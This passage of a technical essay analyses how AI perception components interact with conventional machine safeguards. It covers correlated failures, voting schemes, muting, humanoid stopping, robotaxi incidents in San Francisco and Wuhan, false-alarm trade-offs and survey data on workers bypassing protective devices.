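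Littlewood and Rushby explain why the second factor is usually larger than the camera's ordinary miss rate. Some demands are difficult for any detector, so a miss by one channel is evidence that the demand is difficult. Experiments confirmed that programs written separately for the same task tend to fail on the same inputs.

The effect can be large even when difficult demands are rare. Suppose the conventional safeguard is a laser scanner, which may fail to detect black clothing, and the invented average miss rates are still 1 in 10,000 for the scanner and 1 in 100 for the camera. One entrant in a thousand wears black in a dim corner of the hall, where the scanner misses 1 person in 20 and the camera 1 in 2. Among these people, and among everyone else, the two devices miss independently. Together they still miss about 25 people per million, nearly all of them wearing black, so adding the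 camera makes misses only four times rarer, not a hundred times.

Two neural networks have even more in common. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated …*, trained networks on small standard image collections and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting values. Even the most diverse networks made errors with a correlation close to 0.60. If that held for two person detectors that each miss 1 person in 100, the second would also miss about 60% of the people missed by the first. Giving the networks input from different simulated sensors lowered the correlation more than separate training did, but their errors were still not independent. A special training formula could remove the correlation on average, but it made the individual networks worse. These were toy problems, so 0.60 is not an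 estimate for factory cameras, but the results show that separately trained networks cannot be assumed to fail independently.

Sharing equipment can also make the AI and the conventional safeguard fail together. If the AI uses data from the laser scanner itself, a dirty scanner window degrades both safeguards, and if both run on one computer, a single software fault may disable both. A shared power supply matters mainly when it damages both devices, since a fail-safe interlock stops the machine if the supply fails. A shared mounting is easy to overlook, but a forklift that bends a common post can leave the scanner and the camera both pointed at the wrong patch of floor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults of this kind, in which positions are wrong while each sensor still appears to work normally, as well as software faults that freeze or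 delay data before the system combines the sensors' readings.

Field data suggest that engineers underestimate common causes of failure even in conventional equipment. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed a common-cause factor β of 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook. For gas detectors the value rose from 7% to 15%. Results varied widely between installations, and the PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated the factors. The 2015 study covered groups of similar components. A light curtain and a camera differ more, so they may share fewer causes of failure, but a designer has to show this.

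Littlewood and Rushby found one situation in which the probabilities for two channels can legitimately be multiplied. The protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B has a software channel of about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired channel, and either can shut down the reactor. The simple channel might contain no design fault at all. Whether it contains one is settled before any demand arises, so for given values of the two probabilities, the chance that both channels fail through design faults is at most the complex channel's miss rate times the chance that the simple one has a design fault. In the robot cell, a camera that misses 1 in 100 and an interlock with a 1% chance of a design fault would give a limit of 1 in 10,000. Hardware failures and mistakes in requirements common to both channels add to this risk. The method works best when the interlock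 is simple enough for assessors to analyse its design completely, so a neural network is unsuitable for that role.

### Voting on whether to stop

Process plants have long had to choose how many sensors must agree before a shutdown. In one-out-of-two (1oo2) voting, either sensor can stop the plant. In 2oo2, both must signal a stop, and in 2oo3, any two of the three are enough. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) gives example values for missed demands and unnecessary stops, but these values leave out common-cause failures. The columns with β = 10% include those failures, using formulae from Ye's *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020) and from the functional-safety firm exida.

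| Voting | PFD | PFD with β = 10% | Unnecessary stops, relative to one device | The same with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device | 0.033 | 0.033 | 1 | 1 |
| 1oo2 | 0.0014 | 0.0045 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2oo2 | 0.066 | 0.063 | 1/1,550 | 1/10 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0043 | 0.0068 | 1/520 | 1/10 |

A second device in 1oo2 makes missed demands 24 times rarer if there are no common causes, but only about 7 times rarer with β at 10%. Even without common causes, the probability of a missed demand is higher than 0.033 squared (0.0011), because hidden faults accumulate in both devices between inspections, so both are most likely to be out of order shortly before the next one. Common causes also remove most of the protection that 2oo2 and 2oo3 give against unnecessary stops, because a single disturbance can trip several sensors at once.

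An AI that can only add stops forms a 1oo2 arrangement with the interlock. One that can overrule the interlock forms a 2oo2 arrangement, which Kenexis considers suitable only for functions with low requirements, such as SIL 1. *SafeDSE* (2026), which catalogues computer architectures for safety functions, uses "2-of-2" differently, to mean comparing two channels so that a disagreement reveals a fault. If every disagreement stops the machine, this arrangement protects people as 1oo2 does in a process plant.

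In 2oo3 voting, one faulty channel can neither prevent a stop nor cause one. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, illustrate this with a car that brakes if at least two of its camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect a pedestrian. In a thousand invented encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. After an allowance for the small sample, the calculated chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, so the calculation needs about a hundredth of the test data. But it is valid only if the sensors fail independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for this first analysis because the sensors work on different principles. A thousand encounters could not confirm this, because even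 if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in them, the true rate of joint misses might still be one or two per thousand, which could be more than a hundred times the calculated figure.

Voting can also give an AI the power to overrule without anyone intending it. Suppose two of the invented light curtains, each missing 1 demand in 10,000, protect a cell in 1oo2. If their failures are independent, together they miss one demand in 100 million. The builder then adds the camera and changes to 2oo3, which reduces unnecessary stops. But if one curtain fails and the camera also misses the demand, the two outvote the working curtain. The three together miss about two demands per million, which may still be good enough but is 200 times as many as the two curtains missed.

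Voting among networks has the same weakness. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a perception system for automated vehicles in which a voter excludes AI models whose outputs deviate strongly from the others. This removes a faulty model when the others are correct, but if most of the models fail to detect a pedestrian, the voter could exclude the one that was right. The design therefore also has a separate path that uses simpler algorithms without AI.

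Ye's formula for unnecessary stops from two different devices in 1oo2 adds their rates. If an interlock trips unnecessarily once a month and a camera once a day, the machine will have about 31 unnecessary stops a month, nearly all from the camera. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found a similar trade-off from combining three kinds of monitor on a camera system for landing aircraft. The combined safety gain was nearly the sum of the separate gains, but each monitor made the system less available. One reduced availability only slightly on normal images but much more on degraded ones, so a rate of unnecessary stops measured in good conditions may not hold in bad ones.

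### Letting a pallet through

Light curtains that can be overruled are common, although the power to overrule looks very bad in the invented example. SICK's *Safe material flow* quotes the definition of muting in ISO 13849, a "temporary automatic suspension" of a safety function. When a loaded pallet approaches a light curtain, sensors detect it and the control system ignores the curtain while the pallet passes. If the plant needs deliveries, the fair comparison for an AI is therefore with muting rather than with a curtain that always stops the machine.

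Muting has its own gaps. The automation company ABB says the sensors that trigger it need not be fail-safe, but requires two of them and a production sequence that keeps people out while the curtain is muted. IPESearch's *Safer alternatives to muting* describes plants that use the pallet as the trigger. This is not permitted, because a person could disable the curtain by putting an empty pallet in the opening. A camera might well recognise the person beside the pallet.

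An engineer can state in advance what triggers conventional muting, such as two sensors blocked in a certain order, but nobody can list the images that a learned model will classify as "pallet", and these may include people carrying boxes. It would be safer to let the conventional sensors decide when to mute and let the camera only cancel the muting when the model detects a person. The camera could then reduce the misses that muting causes, and if the model missed a person, the plant would be no less safe than before. False detections would still interrupt some deliveries. This arrangement also can't let pallets through where conventional muting does not work, for instance because goods in mesh containers give the sensors no stable signal. The commercial case for an AI that can overrule the safeguard is strongest in those situations.

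Littlewood and Rushby recount an aviation incident, not involving AI, that shows the risk of letting a better-informed system overrule a simpler one. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that the system rated healthier had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A simpler device measured the fuel levels independently and could trigger a low-level warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think it plausible that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more data. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the simple device should always be able to trigger the warning.

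### When the demands change

The calculations so far treat d and m as fixed, but installing an AI function can change both. If a camera slows a robot whenever someone approaches, fewer people will reach the light curtain while the arm is moving fast. Those who do may be the ones the camera failed to recognise, so a miss rate measured for the curtain before the camera was installed may no longer apply.

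In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli used a driving simulator to show that training a neural network to drive better can make the whole car less safe, because the mistakes it still makes are harder for a conventional monitor to correct. The network drove the car, and the monitor, which had its own lidar, braked when it detected an imminent collision. They tested five stages of the network's training on 2,400 trips each, with and without the monitor. In traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles, further training reduced crashes without the monitor from 0.69 to 0.51 per kilometre. But the monitor prevented only 60% of the later version's crashes, compared with 75% of the earlier version's, so crashes with the monitor active rose from about 0.17 to 0.20 per kilometre.

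Crash rates this high don't represent real cars, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that the effect can occur. The AI in their study was also the driver, not the safeguard. But the same reasoning applies to any pair of systems in which one determines the situations the other has to handle. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that the pair must be assessed together after every change to the learned part, which takes much more work than testing each part separately.

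### Can an add-only function increase risk?

There is a strong argument that adding an AI to a conventional interlock can't raise the chance of a missed demand if the AI's only output is a contact wired in series with the interlock's. The AI can then cut the power but can't restore it once the interlock has cut it, so the interlock still meets every demand it would have met alone. This holds even if the AI is badly trained, fails on the same people as the interlock or never reacts. The argument doesn't require failure rates or assume that the AI and the interlock fail independently, so an assessor can accept it without understanding the network.

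This holds only if the wiring is as described. An AI that shares a network with the interlock might delay the stop signal by 0.1 seconds, during which a walking person covers 160 millimetres. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) discusses the related case of a conventional monitor that supervises a learned part. Under IEC 61508, the developers must show that the two are sufficiently independent, including that a failure in one does not spread to the other. The learned part can then count as not safety-related, provided the monitor meets the full SIL.

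Restarting is another weak point. A person who has walked through a light curtain no longer interrupts its beams. If the AI may restart the robot when it detects nobody, it does more than add stops, because it replaces the person who previously had to check the cell and press a button.

The argument also covers only the first part of the harm sum, and only if the demands stay the same. It fails if the stops injure people, or if workers take more chances because they trust the camera. Ye adds that frequent unnecessary trips lead operators to bypass a safety function. If the bypass also disabled the interlock, it would remove the protection the argument depends on.

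Finally, the interlock has to stay as reliable as it was without the camera. A builder who relies on the camera might inspect the interlock ten times less often, so that it misses 1 demand in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the two fail independently, together they miss 1 in 100,000, which is still ten times better than the original interlock alone. But if the camera misses half of the demands that the interlock misses, together they miss 1 in 2,000, which is five times worse than the original interlock alone.

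## Is stopping always safe?

Fail-safe design protects people only if the machine has a safe state that it can reach at any moment and then hold. For a robot arm bolted to the floor, that state is being stopped. Whatever the arm is doing when the contactors open and cut its power, it stops within a known distance, and spring-loaded brakes hold it there until someone restores the power.

Other machines have no such state, or can reach it only some of the time. A two-legged robot falls over without power. A car can stop almost anywhere, but stopping in the fast lane puts its passengers in danger. A chemical reactor may keep producing heat after the operators shut off the feed. For these machines, the harm s from an unnecessary stop is no longer small in the harm sum from the previous section. People can also get hurt because the stop goes wrong, even when the safeguard detects the danger in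 time.

### A robot that needs power to stand still

Machine-control standards such as ISO 13849-1 assume that a machine becomes harmless once it loses power. Ding and colleagues call this property "fail-passive", and they use the term "fail-passive gap" for the problem that walking robots pose for the standards. A humanoid has an active safe state, meaning it stands still only while its motors, sensors and balance software keep working.

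To test how far established safety methods apply to humanoids, researchers built a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell for a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two workstations along a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When somebody interrupted the curtain, a safety controller sent a stop command over a wireless link that numbered its messages and checked them for errors. Software on the robot's own computer then told the walking controller to halt and stand. The cell had no contactors to cut the robot's power, because the robot would have fallen without it.

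An assessor can calculate a PFH in the usual way for the part of the chain that ends at the safety controller's output. Ding and colleagues have not yet done this for their own devices, but Siemens' reference values show that a chain of this class can reach PL e. They could not rate the rest of the chain, because the robot's computer is ordinary commercial hardware and nobody has established how often the walking controller fails or what share of its faults a self-test would detect. The PFH of the whole chain remains unknown while any stage is unrated, however reliable the light curtain is.

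The response times show how much depends on the part without a rating.

| Step | Time | Basis | Can established methods rate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Data sheet | Yes |
| Input module | 4–10 ms | Configured | Yes |
| Safety controller | 15–40 ms | Measured | Yes |
| Wireless message | 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms | Measured; limit configured | Yes |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms | Measured | No |
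| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measured | No |

The slowest measured and specified values add up to 1.12 seconds, and the robot's own part is 91% of that. A walking person covers 1.8 metres in this time, which is more than the short side of the cell. If a message gets lost and the robot reacts only when the 192-millisecond watchdog runs out, the total rises to about 1.27 seconds and the distance to just over 2 metres. The worst case of 1.1 seconds that Ding and colleagues give leaves out this delay. If the robot is also walking towards the curtain at half a metre per second, it comes more than half a metre closer before it stops, so the cell's designers have to restrict where it walks and how fast.

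Stopping faster can make the robot fall. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but in mid-step it stands on one leg and must first put the other foot down where it can brake the robot's momentum. A controller that froze every joint at once could topple the robot onto the person it was meant to protect. The curtain must therefore be far enough away to allow for the slowest case, a stop command that arrives in mid-step.

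A robot that has already stopped can still fall because of a software fault, a failed sensor, an overloaded motor or a hard push. The watchdog covers a failed wireless link, but not a crash of the balance software. For now, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting the walking speed and the number of stops, and physically protecting people from a falling robot. They have not yet measured the stopping distance at different speeds or the rate of unnecessary stops.

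Ding and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids governs how a balancing robot stops. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, was revised in 2025 but is still based on the assumption that robots are safe without power. The stop category is also uncertain. The G1's halt seems to resemble category 1, but the power stays on afterwards, as in category 2.

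This gap would exist without AI. The detector in the cell is an ordinary light curtain, and a hand-coded balance controller would also need power to keep a two-legged machine upright. But training the controller from data makes the gap harder to close, because an assessor must then judge a learned component in the reaction stage, where a conventional machine has two contactors.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

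If a humanoid can stop safely only from some positions, detecting when it is about to leave them would help. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do this for a G1 that picks an object from a conveyor cart, carries it across the room and puts it down. Three of the four people behind the light-curtain cell also worked on this study.

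The network estimates V(x), the probability that a fixed fallback controller, started now, would bring the robot to a standing pose within a time limit and without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstretched joint. Here x is the robot's present state, including its posture and motion. If the estimate drops below a threshold α, the monitor starts the stop itself, before a safe stop becomes impossible.

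Nobody can calculate V(x) exactly for a machine with 29 joints, and testing stops on the real robot would wreck it. Sun and colleagues therefore simulated stops from moments in recorded runs of the task and labelled each stop a success or a failure. They then took more samples around the moments where the network's predictions were wrong. This gave nearly the same accuracy as sampling every run evenly, with about 40% less data.

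In most of the failed stops in simulation, the robot stood still but its arms hit something on their way to the default pose, because the fallback controller had no information about the surroundings. This happened mainly while the robot was picking up or putting down its load. In even samples of the task, such moments made up about 28% in simulation and 35% in the runs recorded on the real robot. If a monitor stopped the robot before each of them, the robot could hardly pick anything up. A better fallback would be more useful, for instance one that draws the arms back before raising them. Sun and colleagues propose using the failures to improve the fallback controller, and adding a recovery movement that brings the robot back to a position from which it can stop.

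In five new runs on the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the dangerous moments, those from which a stop would fail, but raised false alarms in 30% of the harmless ones. Simulated stops again supplied the correct answers, so these figures measure agreement with the simulator. A stricter threshold raised recognition of dangerous moments to 99.4% in simulation, but then 38% of harmless moments also counted as dangerous. When the simulated friction exceeded the range used in training, recognition fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the feet gripped instead of slipping slightly and the robot tripped as it braked.

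Sun and colleagues conclude from the value above 99% that the monitor meets the requirements of SIL 2, but the value does not show this. For a function in constant use, SIL 2 limits the dangerous failures per hour, and that rate cannot be derived from the share of moments the monitor sorted correctly in a simulator. Nor is that share evidence against systematic faults, such as errors on a floor that the simulation did not cover. Ding and colleagues think the same monitor can reduce the remaining risk, but that a data-driven prediction does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

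### The car that moved after it had stopped

A car stays upright without power, so the problem is where it stops. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the remaining risk need not be minimal, because the definition only requires a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

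A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can go wrong. The robotaxi company Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published it with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked a quarter of a second before the impact, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h), ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped less than two seconds later with her underneath.

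The car drove off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Its software was designed to stop the car on the spot after a severe collision (an "emergency stop") and to pull over to the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a milder one. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because of an error in its digital map. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It came to a final stop when her body held back one of the rear wheels and the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault.

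Koopman notes that the car might have continued for up to 100 feet without that fault response. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars that November because the cars might pull over after a collision when they should have stayed where they were.

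Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident. The sensors and tracking software lost the pedestrian's position, the kind of functional insufficiency that also affects camera-based safeguards. Misclassifying her as something other than a pedestrian was not the cause, because after a collision the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a person. A fixed rule then made the car move based on the wrong position. A rule to stay put after hitting anything that might be a person would have prevented the dragging, even with the same tracking error.

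### When many cars stop at once

Other drivers can usually get around a single stopped car. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reports that some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo (2026) explained the causes to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but when conditions are uncertain they may ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for the answer, which normally takes little time. At about five in the afternoon, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service an hour later. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more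 among the 829 cars that drove in the affected area that day. In over 96% of these stops the car drove on, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. The count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. Waymo knows of two cars that police, firefighters or other emergency personnel had to move.

Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car at one broken traffic light, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars request confirmation at once, which amounts to a common-cause failure across a fleet. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and an earthquake, flood or fire could freeze hundreds of robotaxis in the same way. Stanford CIS observed stopped robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and suggests that staff may have to free them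 in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). One passenger told City News Service that he sat for nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road while trucks sped past on both sides (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). The police reported no injuries, although Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) mentions minor collisions.

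The police cited only a "system failure". 凤凰网科技's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says the cars stopped on the spot because they lost their connection to Baidu's servers, which is plausible but unconfirmed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the company had still not disclosed the cause, although service had returned to some outer districts in August.

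If the commentary is right, the cars in Wuhan stopped because they lost their link, just as the humanoid in its cell does. Stopping is good fail-safe design behind a conveyor and a light curtain, but on a ring road it leaves people sitting between lanes of trucks. A car that loses its link still has its sensors, brakes and steering, so it could drive to the roadside by itself. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require the car's own system to carry out a reasonable manoeuvre when communication becomes unstable or remote help fails.

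AI played a different part in the two cities. In San Francisco, the driving software could not always decide by itself whether to cross, so Waymo relied on people as a backup but then had too few of them. In Wuhan, the suspected cause was a lost server connection, which would also have stopped a fleet running entirely conventional software if it had been designed to respond the same way.

### Shutdown and restart in process plants

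In a process plant, designers have to define the safe state part by part. They choose which way a spring should move each valve when the power or compressed air fails. A fuel valve normally springs shut, while a cooling-water valve may have to spring open. Cutting the power to a plant can therefore be safe, but only because designers have worked out in advance what every valve should do.

Chemicals already in a reactor may go on reacting and giving off heat after the plant's valves have moved, so cooling and stirring may have to continue. Nuclear power stations have this problem on the largest scale. A shutdown ends the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay at first still produces about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full heat. The reactor is then in an active safe state, which lasts only as long as the cooling pumps can run. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the running reactors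 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as intended. The tsunami then disabled the power supply for cooling, and three reactor cores melted.

Restarting brings further hazards. Operators take the plant through levels, temperatures and flows that it rarely reaches otherwise, and they do more by hand. They also have to bypass some protective functions temporarily, such as a low-flow trip, which would prevent any start from zero. In March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while restarting a unit after maintenance. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

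Neither accident involved AI, and the restart in Texas City followed planned work rather than a false alarm. But every unnecessary shutdown also leads to a restart. If an AI shuts down a plant that was running normally, it exposes people to the hazards of shutting down and restarting without preventing an accident.

### Stopping in stages

Designers can reduce these conflicts by starting with mild responses and moving to severe ones later. When a person approaches a robot, the robot might first slow down, then hold its position under power, then make a full stop, and finally lose power. Slowing down early shortens the later stop, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A vehicle that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 16.7 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but only 4.2 metres from 5.

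A learned component fits well into the early stages. If a camera mistakes a coat on a hook for a person and slows the robot, the robot loses a few seconds. If the camera misses a person, a light curtain can still trigger the full stop. Each stage can fail, so a designer needs a rule for moving on to the next. The last resort on a spindle is to cut the power, but a standing humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. Cutting the power might become an option if the robot first squats or sits down until its frame rests on something solid.

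Cruise's published report describes how the company graded its cars' responses to faults by what a car could still do. A car with a harmless fault finished its shift, and one with a tolerable fault completed its trip under stricter limits and returned to the depot. A more serious fault made the car pull over and park. If the main driving system had partly failed, a secondary system slowed the car gradually while steering it out of places such as intersections. The car braked to a quick stop in its lane only if the main system had failed completely. This order is sensible because stopping in the lane is dangerous in traffic but requires the least from a damaged car.

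A controller that chooses a safe state to suit the situation needs correct information about its surroundings, a weakness that the collision exposed. An error in perception can cause the wrong kind of stop as well as a missed one. A fixed arm does not have this problem, because the same stop suits every situation. Errors in perception are the clearest danger that AI itself adds here, beyond those that come from balance, traffic or heat. A designer can limit this danger by choosing as the default whatever does least harm if the information is wrong.

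Another answer is to stop while a safe stop is still possible, as Sun and colleagues try to do for the humanoid. Often this needs no learned model. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco. A simple rule could send a car to a parking space while it still has enough charge to get there. Floods are harder because the car has to judge the water ahead. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm.

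Machinery standards also forbid automatic restarts. In the humanoid cell, the robot stays still after every stop until an operator has cleared the open side and confirmed this on a control panel. Waiting there does little harm, though it may leave a cube half gripped. On a road, waiting can be dangerous. In the two San Francisco cases, problems arose when the Cruise car moved without requesting human input and when the Waymo cars stayed stopped because their requests had gone unanswered.

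A rule can treat a pedestrian collision differently from a dark traffic light. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian should not move again without at least approval from remote staff. Such approvals would rarely be needed, since the Cruise crash was the first pedestrian injury involving one of the company's cars in over five million miles of driving. Dark traffic lights are common and can affect a whole district at once, so a fleet that needs human permission at each one will run out of staff during a power cut. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a blacked-out area for all its cars, which reduces the number of confirmations they need.

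## What do unnecessary stops and over-reliance cost?

Stopping and restarting a machine has direct dangers, and unnecessary stops can also cause harm later if workers tire of the interruptions and switch the safeguard off, or if engineers add a delay to prevent needless stops. A safeguard that rarely gives trouble can also add risk, because people may come to rely on it and take less care.

### Why most stops can be false

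Lowering the score threshold of a learned safeguard makes it detect more people but also stop for more coats, cones and shadows. As long as some people score lower than some objects, no threshold can prevent both missed people and unnecessary stops.

Because real danger is rare, this is worse than one would expect from the error rates. In the table, whose numbers are all invented, a camera system makes a million checks. One in 10,000 is a real demand, so there are 100 demands and 999,900 harmless checks.

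| Threshold | Demands detected | False alarms in harmless checks | Missed demands | Unnecessary stops | Unnecessary stops per justified stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 0.01% | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| Middle | 99% | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Low | 99.9% | 1% | 0.1 | 10,000 | 100 |

At the middle setting, the camera is right in more than 99.8% of its checks, yet ten of every eleven stops are false. Each further gain in detection also requires more extra stops than the last. Going from the high to the middle setting prevents four missed demands but adds 900 stops, or 225 for each missed demand prevented. Going from the middle to the low setting adds about 10,000 stops for each missed demand prevented, which is worthwhile only if one missed demand does more harm than about 10,000 extra stops.

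The ratio of unnecessary to justified stops depends on the workplace as much as on the camera. If better fencing cuts real demands to one check in 100,000, the same camera at the middle setting makes about 100 unnecessary stops for each justified one. The site is safer, but almost every stop the workers see is unnecessary.

Combining several frames reduces unnecessary stops but delays necessary ones. If the software decided on every frame at 25 frames per second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 90 false detections an hour. Requiring three detections in a row would reduce this to about one unnecessary stop in 11,000 hours, if errors in successive frames are independent. The two extra frames take 80 milliseconds, in which a walking person covers 128 millimetres. The rule also misses more people, because a camera that recognises a person in 99% of frames recognises them in all of the first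 three only 97% of the time. Requiring two detections within three frames would catch 99.97% of people in the first three frames, but would cause an unnecessary stop every five or six hours.

However, false detections tend to repeat from frame to frame, just as missed detections do. If each false detection has a 50% chance of repeating in the next frame, the three-in-a-row rule removes only three quarters of the false alarms and still adds the same delay.

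### When workers switch the safeguard off

The German accident insurers have studied what people do with safeguards that get in their way. The first large study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), combined a questionnaire with inspections in metalworking companies. About 65% of the 940 questionnaires came from inspectors and safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that 37% of protective devices were bypassed. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. The respondents knew the companies, but nobody counted the devices. Safety specialists employed by the companies gave a lower estimate, just under a third.

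The most common reason people gave for bypassing safeguards was time. According to the full report from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, 43% of the reasons respondents gave concerned faster work, time pressure or higher output. When inspectors examined 202 bypassed safeguards on site, operators mentioned speed and a better view of the work. On roughly 30% to 40% of the machines whose safeguards people had bypassed for automatic running or setting up, there was no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. In more than two thirds of cases where somebody had bypassed a safeguard for a special task, it stayed bypassed when the machine went back to automatic running.

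Operators also thought bypassing was less dangerous than the inspectors did. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the added danger at 2.5 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. The report suggests that months of work without an accident had led operators to believe that nothing would happen. There had been 27 accidents on the 202 machines, though bypassing may not have caused all of them.

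DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a newer survey, covers more industries. Between 2020 and 2022, 839 people, most of them safety professionals, answered its questions. They estimated that 27% of machines had a bypassed safeguard, including 10% where the bypass was permanent. Most respondents also believed that bypassing had declined over ten years. But the 27% cannot be compared directly with the earlier 37%, which counts devices in metalworking rather than machines in all sectors. The newer estimate for wood and metal companies is 40% of machines. This does not show that bypassing has increased, because a machine with four guards counts as bypassed even if only one of them is.

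Both surveys found that people seldom bypass light curtains and similar devices. In the newer one, 15% of respondents said that this happens frequently or permanently, against 45% for movable guards such as interlocked doors. DGUV attributes the difference to how little such devices hinder the work. A camera that lets a worker approach a slow-moving machine to clear a jam likewise removes a reason for bypassing. Respondents evidently hope for this, since 72% named "intelligent safeguards", a group that includes cameras able to tell people from machinery, as a way to prevent bypassing, and no other measure scored higher. Neither survey covered false alarms, though, and a camera that stops the machine ten times unnecessarily for every justified stop may lose this advantage.

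Switching off a safeguard even briefly can cancel a gain in detection. Suppose a manufacturer lowers the invented camera's threshold from the middle to the low setting, so that it misses 0.1% of demands instead of 1%. If the extra stops lead operators to switch it off for just over four minutes in an eight-hour shift, the share of missed demands returns to 1%. The real loss would probably be larger, because this calculation treats demands as evenly spread over the shift. According to the newer survey, people most often bypass safeguards while clearing faults, when their hands may be close to the moving parts.

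Managers have some influence over bypassing. Companies that tolerated it had bypassed safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 23% at other companies. Bypassing had led to an accident at 37% of the companies that tolerated it and 18% of the others. Tolerance may not be the whole cause, since a company that is careless about guards is likely to be careless about other things.

### The one-second delay in Uber's test car

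Designers can also suppress false alarms before any user complains. On 18 March 2018, a test car from the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

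The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she was standing still or travelling along the next lane. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

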